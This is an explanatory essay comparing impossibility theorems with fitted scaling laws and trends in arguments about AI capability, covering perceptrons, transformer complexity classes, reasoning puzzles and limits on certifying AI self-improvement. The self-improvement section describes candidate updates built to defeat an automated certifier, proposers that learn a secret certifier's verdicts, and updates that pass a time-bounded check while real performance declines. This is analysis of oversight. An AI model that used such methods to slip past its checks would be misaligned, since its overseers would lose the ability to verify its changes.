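# Limit theorems and scaling laws as claims about AI capability

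## What theorems, fitted laws and trends each claim

People cite both limit theorems and scaling laws in arguments about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) can become. A limit theorem, in this context, is a proof that a formally defined class of systems cannot do something. (Probability theory uses the same term for other results, such as the central limit theorem.) A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Writers who expect AI to stall tend to cite theorems, while those who expect it to keep improving tend to cite scaling laws, often along with a trend line over time.

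Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* recounts how a blogger in 2026 publicised a paper by the computer scientist Hector Zenil under the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" That April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The proof and the measurements can both be sound, because a theorem and a measured trend are different kinds of claim and go wrong in different ways.

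### Theorems and bridge premises

A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows". Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat plane add up to 180 degrees. If a pilot flies from the North Pole to the equator, follows the equator a quarter of the way round the globe, and flies back to the Pole, her route is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This shows that the Earth's surface is not a flat plane, but it doesn't refute Euclid's theorem, which assumes one.

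Applying a theorem to a real AI system requires a bridge premise, the unproved statement that the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The proof cannot establish this premise because it covers only formally defined objects, and whether a given chatbot is such an object is an engineering question. Data can show that the premise is false, and a developer can make it false for the next system by building that system differently. Neither would refute a correctly proved theorem.

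Flatness is also a scope condition of Euclid's theorem, meaning a stated condition that must hold for the theorem to apply. Failing to apply is different from being false. "The angles of this flat triangle add up to 200 degrees" is false, whereas Euclid's theorem is still true but gives no information about the pilot's route, which is not flat. Similarly, showing that a limit theorem does not cover a certain system removes one reason to think the system will fail, but gives no reason to think it will succeed.

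Zenil's theorem concerns a model that trains on its own output while the supply of outside information shrinks to nothing, a condition the blogger's title left out. The current version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), calls its central thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem".

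Definitions can also introduce bridge premises. Web Directions discusses a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that language models must "hallucinate". The word ordinarily means making up facts, but the proof uses it for any failure to reproduce exactly the output of a computable function, which is a function that some computer program could calculate. A pocket calculator also hallucinates under this definition. The proof may be correct, but a reader who takes "hallucinate" in its everyday sense adds a premise that nobody has proved.

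### Loss, compute and power laws

A fitted law starts from measurements, and for language models the usual measurement is the loss. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not train on, and a lower average is better.

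The loss falls as parameters, training data and compute increase. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training data is the text the model learns from, counted in tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly six per parameter per token.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute), so long as the other two were not in short supply. A power law is a relation y = a·x^k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, so a power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. In their data,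 doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

The straight line cannot go on for ever, because it heads towards a loss of zero and text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she ordered a cup of", the cleverest reader alive does not know whether tea or coffee comes next. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they noted that performance had to flatten out before the loss reached zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper, put the flattening into the formula. In a simplified version with one quantity x, the loss becomes

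L = E + a·x^(−k)

where the constant E is the irreducible loss, the floor below which the fitted curve never falls. The paper interprets E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which should match the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows all the probabilities.

Fitting only finds the value of E that brings the curve closest to the points, so that interpretation is a further premise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks trained to reproduce a language model's internal activity. A large enough network could copy its input perfectly, so the researchers expected the error to have no floor. But the formula fitted substantially worse without one, and they could not fully explain why. Taken alone, a constant in a fitted formula is weak evidence that actual performance has a limit at that value.

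### Two curves through three points

To see how much difference the floor can make, suppose a laboratory trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 2.00, 1.50 and 1.25.

One candidate is L = 1 + C^(−0.301), a curve with a floor of 1. The part of the loss above the floor is 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25 at the three points, so it halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the curve fits all three points exactly. The other candidate, L = 2·C^(−0.102), has no floor. It is the straight line on logarithmic axes through the first and last points, and it misses the middle point by about 5%.

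| Compute | Measured loss | Curve with a floor of 1 | Straight line on log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | none | 1.125 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 1.016 | 0.49 |

If training runs vary by a few per cent for accidental reasons, a 5% miss gives the laboratory little reason to prefer one curve. Yet at larger amounts of compute the curves give very different forecasts. No amount of compute brings the loss down to 0.9 on the first curve, while about 2,500 units is enough on the second. Two formulas can fit the data almost equally well and still have very different limits, in which case the forecast depends mostly on the choice of formula.

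The exponent is also 0.301 with the floor and 0.102 without it, so leaving out the floor makes improvement above it look about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale as it is. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that, in practice, fits that omit the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents more than twofold.

Real fits, which use dozens or hundreds of runs rather than three invented points, have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial set of runs and found two curves that both had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum but differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the fitted range. For four sets of runs from the literature, they then looked for curves that fit at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns. The most extreme of these differed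 by 14-fold to 146-fold, depending on the set. Part of that spread comes from the procedure, whose fitting error exceeded the minimum by 2% to 180%. A more careful search would narrow the spread, but the artificial example shows that some of it can remain.

The choice of floor can even reverse a comparison. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. When each design had its own floor in the fit, the post-norm design appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond any they had tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead when they fitted the same runs with a shared floor.

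Fitted laws are still useful. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it held up across roughly another order of magnitude. They distrust extrapolation much further out, where comparing two curves amounts to comparing two guesses at the floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used for fitting and those held back for testing. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent alone makes a forecast less certain the further it extends from the data, even before adding uncertainty about the floor.

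### Trends over calendar time

A trend describes how a measure of AI capability changes over time. In the best-known example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 196 days since 2019.

A scaling law predicts approximately what loss a model will reach if it is trained with a given amount of compute. A trend over time also assumes that someone will use that much compute by a given date. For the curve with a floor of 1, if companies increase their compute tenfold every two years, the loss above the floor halves every two years. However steady this decline looks on a chart, it depends on continued funding. If investors stop funding the increases in compute, the trend will stop, but the scaling law will be as accurate as before.

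Researchers also find better methods and decide which skills to train, which can bend a trend upwards. Epoch AI links the recent speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to changes in training that arrived at about the same time. A trend line fitted before those changes would have described its own period fairly well but forecast later progress poorly. The shape of the new trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI tried eight formulas, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and several of the accelerating ones predicted well enough that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. The two-curve problem therefore applies to trends over time as well as to trends over compute.

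### What would count against a claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper used this criterion to distinguish scientific statements from others, and it is also useful for judging forecasts. The curve with a floor of 1 is falsifiable because it rules out every loss below 1, so a single reliable run with a loss of 0.95 would refute it. The laboratory could also test the curve without reaching a loss that low. At 1,000 units of compute, the loss should be about 1.125 if the curve with the floor is right and about 0.99 if the other curve is, a wider gap than any in the original data.

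The vaguer claim that loss has a floor somewhere is almost certainly true for text. But it can't be used to estimate how much improvement is left, because a defender can place the floor just below whatever loss the next model reaches.

When a limit theorem is applied to real systems, observation can refute only the bridge premise, that the theorem covers those systems. A writer who cites the theorem against real systems should therefore say what evidence would show that it doesn't cover them. Similarly, nobody can check the claim that "capability will keep doubling" without a rate, a measure and a date. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a decent example of how to make a claim testable in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They describe a belief common among theorists, that practical neural networks are rough, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, and say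 it would be falsified by showing that finite size brings some general benefit that nothing else can provide.

Anyone whose prediction fails can reply that the case fell outside the law's scope. Sometimes that is fair, as with Hooke's law, under which the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. The law fails for a spring that has been pulled out of shape, but textbooks warn of this in advance. A scope condition added only after a prediction fails deserves much less credit.

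### Regularities that came before their explanations

Nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm began as regularities in measurements and were explained later. They expect the same to happen in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

Kepler's laws of planetary motion are a useful but limited precedent for fitted laws. Kepler published the first two in 1609, and Newton derived all three from gravitation in 1687. The derivation also showed where the laws fail slightly, because the planets pull on one another, and it applied to bodies Kepler had never measured. A fitted law without a theory lacks these benefits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a power law summarises a regime but does not by itself identify the mechanism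 behind it.

But the list contains only successes. Eighteenth-century astronomers also had the Titius–Bode rule, a simple formula that fitted the known planets' distances from the Sun well. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, lay within about 2% of the predicted distance. Ceres, the first asteroid, was found in 1801 almost exactly where the formula predicted a planet and none was known. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while the rule predicted nearly 39. The rule had failed after passing two tests outside the original data, and before 1846 no one had a theory that could have shown those tests were not enough.

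## What a single network pass cannot compute: perceptrons and transformers

The oldest limit theorems about neural networks concern a single pass, in which signals travel once from input to output without looping back. Minsky and Papert proved the best known of these theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s and promoted as a model of perception and learning.

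### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron computes with a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes "and", because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1.

No threshold unit can compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ did the job. Then:

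- inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ
- inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ
- inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ because θ is not negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist.

Researchers knew by 1961 that adding one unit between input and output lets a network compute exclusive or. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows how this "hidden" unit can fire only when both inputs are active and then send −2 to the output unit. If the output unit also receives both inputs directly and has a threshold of 0.5, it fires only when exactly one input is active, which is exclusive or.

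The book's target was therefore larger. The perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed has a first layer of fixed detectors, each of which computes a yes-or-no function of a few points in an image, and a threshold unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. The detectors have to be limited in some way, because one that depended on the whole image could compute the answer alone. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," Minsky and Papert wrote. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any one of its detectors depends on.

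Parity is the question of whether an image has an odd number of black points, and exclusive or (XOR) is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron computing parity must have an order equal to the number of points in the image, which means at least one detector must depend on every point.

The proof turns the perceptron into a polynomial. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity for n points. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are black, so a copy of the perceptron rewired to match any shuffle also computes parity, and so does the average of all these copies. In the average, the weighted sum depends only on m, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. This is because each detector equals a weighted sum of simpler ones that fire when j particular points are all black, with j no larger than k. After averaging, each of these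 contributes in proportion to the number of ways to pick j points from the m black ones, which is a polynomial of degree j. The sum must exceed the threshold for odd m and not for even m, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial needs degree at least n to do that, so k is at least n.

They proved a similar result about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that tests for connectedness needs detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points. But both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer that works step by step. To compute parity, it can scan the image and flip a single bit of memory at every black point.

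### The judgement that multilayer networks would be sterile

The book has no comparable theorem about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. In a short passage near the end, Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem.

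Rosenblatt had a training rule that was certain to find correct weights for a single adjustable layer, if any existed. Nobody had an equally good rule for hidden units, because the desired output doesn't directly specify what a hidden unit should have done. Bernard Widrow of Stanford told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s he had moved to adaptive antennas, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute was turning to robotics.

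These departures came before the book, so it can't have caused them. Olazaran treats the book as the last push in a dispute that neural networks were already losing. Many people later took it as proof that the whole approach was worthless, a reading Olazaran attributes to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols. The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, objected at the time that people can't see at a glance either whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. On this view, a model of human perception doesn't need to compute parity.

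In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training hidden layers. They replaced the threshold's abrupt step with a smooth curve, which let them calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error. The method starts with the errors at the output and works backwards, assigning each hidden unit a share of them. In one demonstration, a network with four hidden units learned parity for four inputs after 45,200 trials. The researchers concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been misplaced.

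Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that nobody could tell whether 45,200 trials was a good or bad result. They expected such methods to deteriorate on larger problems, and no theorem guaranteed success. But today's language models are many-layered networks trained by back-propagation, so their expectation was wrong. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is harsh, because Minsky and Papert had said they were guessing and asked others to test the guess. Their parity theorem still holds. In the 1986 network, every hidden unit received all four inputs, as the theorem requires.

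### Transformers and the class TC⁰

A transformer produces the next token by passing the whole text so far through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions gather information from other positions in parallel. A longer text adds computation to each layer but does not add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input length n, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n.

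Parity is in TC⁰. Gate T₁ checks whether at least one input is 1, T₂ checks whether at least two are, and so on. The sum T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even, and one more gate can output the result. So two or three layers of gates that can use the whole input are enough to compute parity, which a perceptron with local detectors cannot compute.

The theorem is that a transformer cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one pass if its numbers have at most about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not to encode a long text in one number. At this precision, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do each layer's arithmetic, and because the number of layers is also fixed, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the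 bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so the log n limit is not a weakness of the result.

To see what the theorem excludes, imagine a ball under one of five cups and a list of n instructions, such as "swap the second and fourth cups". The puzzle is to find where the ball ends up. It belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. NC¹ contains TC⁰. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a very simple translation turns any other problem in the class into a list of swaps. If one transformer could solve the puzzle in a single pass for lists of every length, the puzzle would be in TC⁰. Every other problem in NC¹ would then be in TC⁰ too, by translation, and the two classes would be the same.

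Complexity theorists generally conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, in which case a transformer cannot solve the five-cup puzzle in a single pass. But nobody had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem. If the classes turned out to be equal, the theorem would still hold but would not rule out the puzzle. The boundary also matches everyday ideas of difficulty poorly, since the same puzzle with four cups is in TC⁰.

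Most of the tasks that Merrill and Sabharwal list are harder, and excluding them relies on safer conjectures. Solving systems of linear equations is excluded if TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of n. This could be true even if TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal. For computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, they cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that needs no conjecture, although it concerns a slightly stricter version of TC⁰ than theirs.

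All these exclusions apply only to sufficiently long inputs. A transformer may handle 20 swaps correctly, and the theorem gives no length at which it must start to fail. The bridge premise, that the theorem's assumptions hold for a real system, is also doubtful for a chatbot, which reads its own earlier output whenever it writes more than one token. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a model that does this falls outside their formal setup.

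### How written steps add computing power

Suppose the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. On each pass, it finds the last position it wrote, finds the next swap, and looks up the result in a small table. A circuit of fixed depth can do this easily. After n passes, the last position written is the answer.

Each pass stays within TC⁰. The extra power comes from making each pass's output part of the next pass's input, so the longest sequence of dependent calculations grows with n while the network stays the same size. The computer that finds parity by flipping one bit gains its advantage in the same way.

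The argument extends to any computer program. Each pass can carry out one step of a simple computer and write down what changed, so a program that takes t steps needs roughly t passes, assuming idealised attention that can always find the most recent entry for a given memory location. What the model can compute therefore depends on how much it may write.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
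|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing that needs more than about log n bits of memory |
| About n | The five-cup puzzle, among others, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The upper limits follow from simulating the model on an ordinary computer. If the model writes only about log n tokens, the computer can store them in about log n bits and recalculate each pass when needed, so a very short chain may add little. If the number of tokens is at most a power of n, so is the total running time, and the problem is therefore in P.

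These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may still fail to find them. Neural network research was in the same position in 1961, when the engineer J. K. Hawkins wrote that hidden layers could in principle compute any function but that nobody knew how to train them.

### The operation count in "Hallucination Stations"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) count operations rather than depth. In a standard transformer, a pass over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes about N²·d operations, whatever the text is about. On their system, the small model Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt, whether about renewable energy or algebra.

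They combine this count with the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that a computer given sufficiently more time can solve some problems it cannot solve with less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, for some n smaller than N, then a language model, or an agent that uses one to carry out tasks, "will unavoidably hallucinate".

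The hierarchy theorem is sound, but it proves only that some problems need the extra time, not which ones. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. A prompt that spells out both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, and a single pass performs more operations than the multiplication needs. A transformer might still get the product wrong, but the operation count gives no reason to expect that.

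The count also covers only one pass, whereas a model makes one pass for each token of a written answer. Sikka and Sikka say they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit, but leave a rigorous analysis to later work. One of their reasons is that each step is still bounded as before. This isn't enough, because many bounded steps can together do what one cannot, as the five-cup puzzle shows. Their other reason is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct for tasks that need exponentially many steps, but developers can raise the token budget, and such tasks are also infeasible for ordinary computers.

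Sikka and Sikka extend the argument to checking answers. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a computer would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes. This is a fair example of checking that something is the best possible, but many useful checks take much less computation. Confirming that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up 20 distances.

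Their definition of hallucination is also unusual. It includes correct answers that a model reaches without properly carrying out the task, so a model could "unavoidably hallucinate" and still answer correctly.

The paper's discussion limits the result to individual models and acknowledges that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Web Directions points out that news reports of a "math ceiling" for AI agents ignored such systems, even though working agents write programs and run them. The computer running the program then performs the n³ operations, and the model only has to write a correct program. The reports were only partly to blame, because the theorem's wording does include agents.

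### Apple's puzzles and the collapse at eight disks

Sikka and Sikka also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple looked for a ceiling experimentally, using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size.

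All five reasoning models fell to near-zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but almost always failed with eight or more. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although most were well below their token limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

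*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objects that the experiment confused reasoning with the length of the answer. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
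| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens couldn't list all the moves for 13 disks, but the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the limit, but suggests that they cut their answers short, and quotes an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". That would explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves, and with 12 disks Claude made its first mistake before move 50.

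Occasional errors explain more of the failures. If a model had a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected error at each token, it would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never. That would look like a sudden collapse even though the model's reliability per token had not changed. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data. With a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, whereas Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and failed much earlier with 12.

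Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is decisive for the larger sizes, but the failure with three pairs still counts. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues scored every attempt as a failure.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. Running such a program would print all 32,767 moves. Writing it is a different task from listing the moves, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. The two experiments are compatible, because these models could write the procedure as a program but could not reliably carry it out for hundreds of moves without running code.

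None of the theorems implies a collapse at eight disks. Each move is easy to work out from the current position, so a model with suitable weights could list every move, given enough tokens. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the river puzzle was hard because larger examples are rare on the web, in which case the ceiling would depend partly on training data. They still suggest that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers", extrapolating from five models available in early 2025. If a model of the same general kind reliably listed the moves for ten disks without running a program, that would be strong evidence against such a barrier for the Tower of Hanoi.

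## Proofs that no machine can certify every improvement or learn every task

A model that can write any number of intermediate steps is not bound by the limits of a single pass, but it still cannot solve problems that no computer program can solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one such problem is determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Performs better than the current version" is a property of this kind, which seems to be a problem for an AI system that rewrites itself and has to check whether each new version is an improvement.

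### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They treat an AI agent as a program. A certifier is another program that takes the current agent p and a candidate replacement q, and always halts with a verdict of "approve" or "reject". In practice, the certifier might be a set of tests or an automated reviewer.

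The theorem is that no certifier can be both sound and complete. A certifier is sound if every replacement it approves is a real improvement, and complete if it approves every real improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current agent p always output 0, so that its score is 0. Now suppose that V is a sound and complete certifier, and consider a candidate q that does the following:

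1. Run V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V approves, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

| Verdict on q | Output of q | Is q an improvement on p? | Property that V lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | No | Soundness |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Completeness |

V always halts, so one of these two cases must occur, and V cannot be both sound and complete. The program q has to run V on its own code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. A simpler example is the quine, a program that prints its own source code.

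Moser and colleagues show that the same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as a success rate or an average reward, as long as some program scores higher than another.

Every certifier must fail on infinitely many pairs. If it failed on only a finite number, a programmer could store the correct verdicts for those pairs in a table, and the corrected certifier would be perfect. But infinitely many failures can be rare among the updates that anyone proposes. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems describe the worst case and do not rule out self-improvement. Software has improved even though human programmers have never had a sound and complete certifier.

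### Search, coin tosses and secret tests

A developer may need to find only one improvement, rather than get a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that no search procedure can do this for every list of proposals that contains an improvement, if any program may generate the list. The result holds even when the procedure can read that program's code.

The construction uses a list whose first candidate outputs 0 if the procedure selects it and 1 if it doesn't. Every other entry is a copy of the current agent. If the procedure selects the first candidate, it gets a program no better than the current agent. If it does anything else, it misses an improvement.

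Letting a certifier use randomness doesn't get around the theorem. Suppose it tosses coins and only has to be right with probability at least two thirds on each pair. If it halts for every sequence of tosses, a deterministic program can work through all the sequences and adopt the more probable verdict. That program would be a perfect certifier, which the theorem rules out.

A developer could also keep the certifier's code secret. The candidate that defeats the certifier would still exist, but whoever proposes updates could no longer construct it directly. Moser and colleagues call this a defence against a specific attacker, and warn that a proposer can learn to predict a secret certifier's verdicts from its past ones. Even a partial defence may be worth having in practice, since a failure that nobody can find on purpose will rarely matter.

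The theorems assume a program that always halts, so they don't cover a certifier that consults a human. This exemption is no evidence that human reviewers are sound and complete.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantees return if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T, and the list of proposals is finite. The search procedure can then run each proposal for T steps and return the first one that scores higher than the current agent. It also needs a time limit on generating each proposal. A candidate can no longer defeat the procedure by running it and doing the opposite, because the procedure takes more than T steps and the candidate scores 0 when it runs out of time.

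Moser and colleagues point out that automated research systems already work within limits like these. The bridge premise of the impossibility theorem is false for such systems, because their developers have chosen a score that a program can calculate.

However, the guarantees cover only the bounded score. To show what this can hide, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each new version gets one more task right within the time limit but gets two fewer right slowly. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

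| Version | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A perfect certifier for the bounded score approves all five updates, while the true score falls by half. This happens even if no candidate examines the certifier. The developer could detect the decline by occasionally testing with a longer time limit. Nobody yet knows how fast the decline could be if the proposer adapted to the testing schedule.

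The example proves that such a decline is possible but doesn't show that it is common. It also assumes that slow answers have value. For a user who needs every answer within the limit, version 5 is the best of the six.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that they used classical proof techniques, and they describe the theorem about certifiers as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They claim to add, for any given certifier, a specific candidate that defeats it, along with the result about search and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees. The specific candidate is the least original of these, since a well-known textbook proof of Rice's theorem builds the same kind of contrary program. The result about the chain of updates doesn't involve undecidability, but it bears most directly on existing systems.

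Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies a similar argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human ability across a very wide range of tasks. He proves that no program, including the agent itself, can correctly certify for every agent whether it is an AGI. He concludes that self-improvement schemes that depend on such a certificate are ill-posed. But a scheme that only checks for progress on a bounded score does not need the certificate.

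### Gödel machines and the Löbian obstacle

Another option is to keep soundness and give up completeness by requiring a proof of every improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, meaning its average future reward. The proof starts from axioms that describe the machine and its environment. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, the machine can make a harmful change even when the proof is valid.

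Moser and colleagues show that any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements. The simple score shows why it must miss some. If a candidate q is known to output 1, replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p does not output 1. If the machine could prove every such improvement, a programmer could decide whether any given program outputs 1 by running the program and the proof search side by side until one of them gave the answer. Rice's theorem rules this out, so some real improvements have no proof.

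A further difficulty arises when an agent designs a successor that will find its own proofs. Suppose both reason in the same formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and the successor will take any action it can prove safe in T. To approve the successor in advance, the agent must prove in T that any action that can be proved safe in T really is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves. The agent can therefore vouch only for actions it has already proved safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to make new decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

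The simplest example is the statement 0 = 1. "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent could give its successor a weaker system, which T can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

The obstacle applies to agents that require proof. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic without proving its consistency from within arithmetic, and an agent that accepts strong evidence can likewise rely on its successor without a proof.

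### The Darwin Gödel Machine

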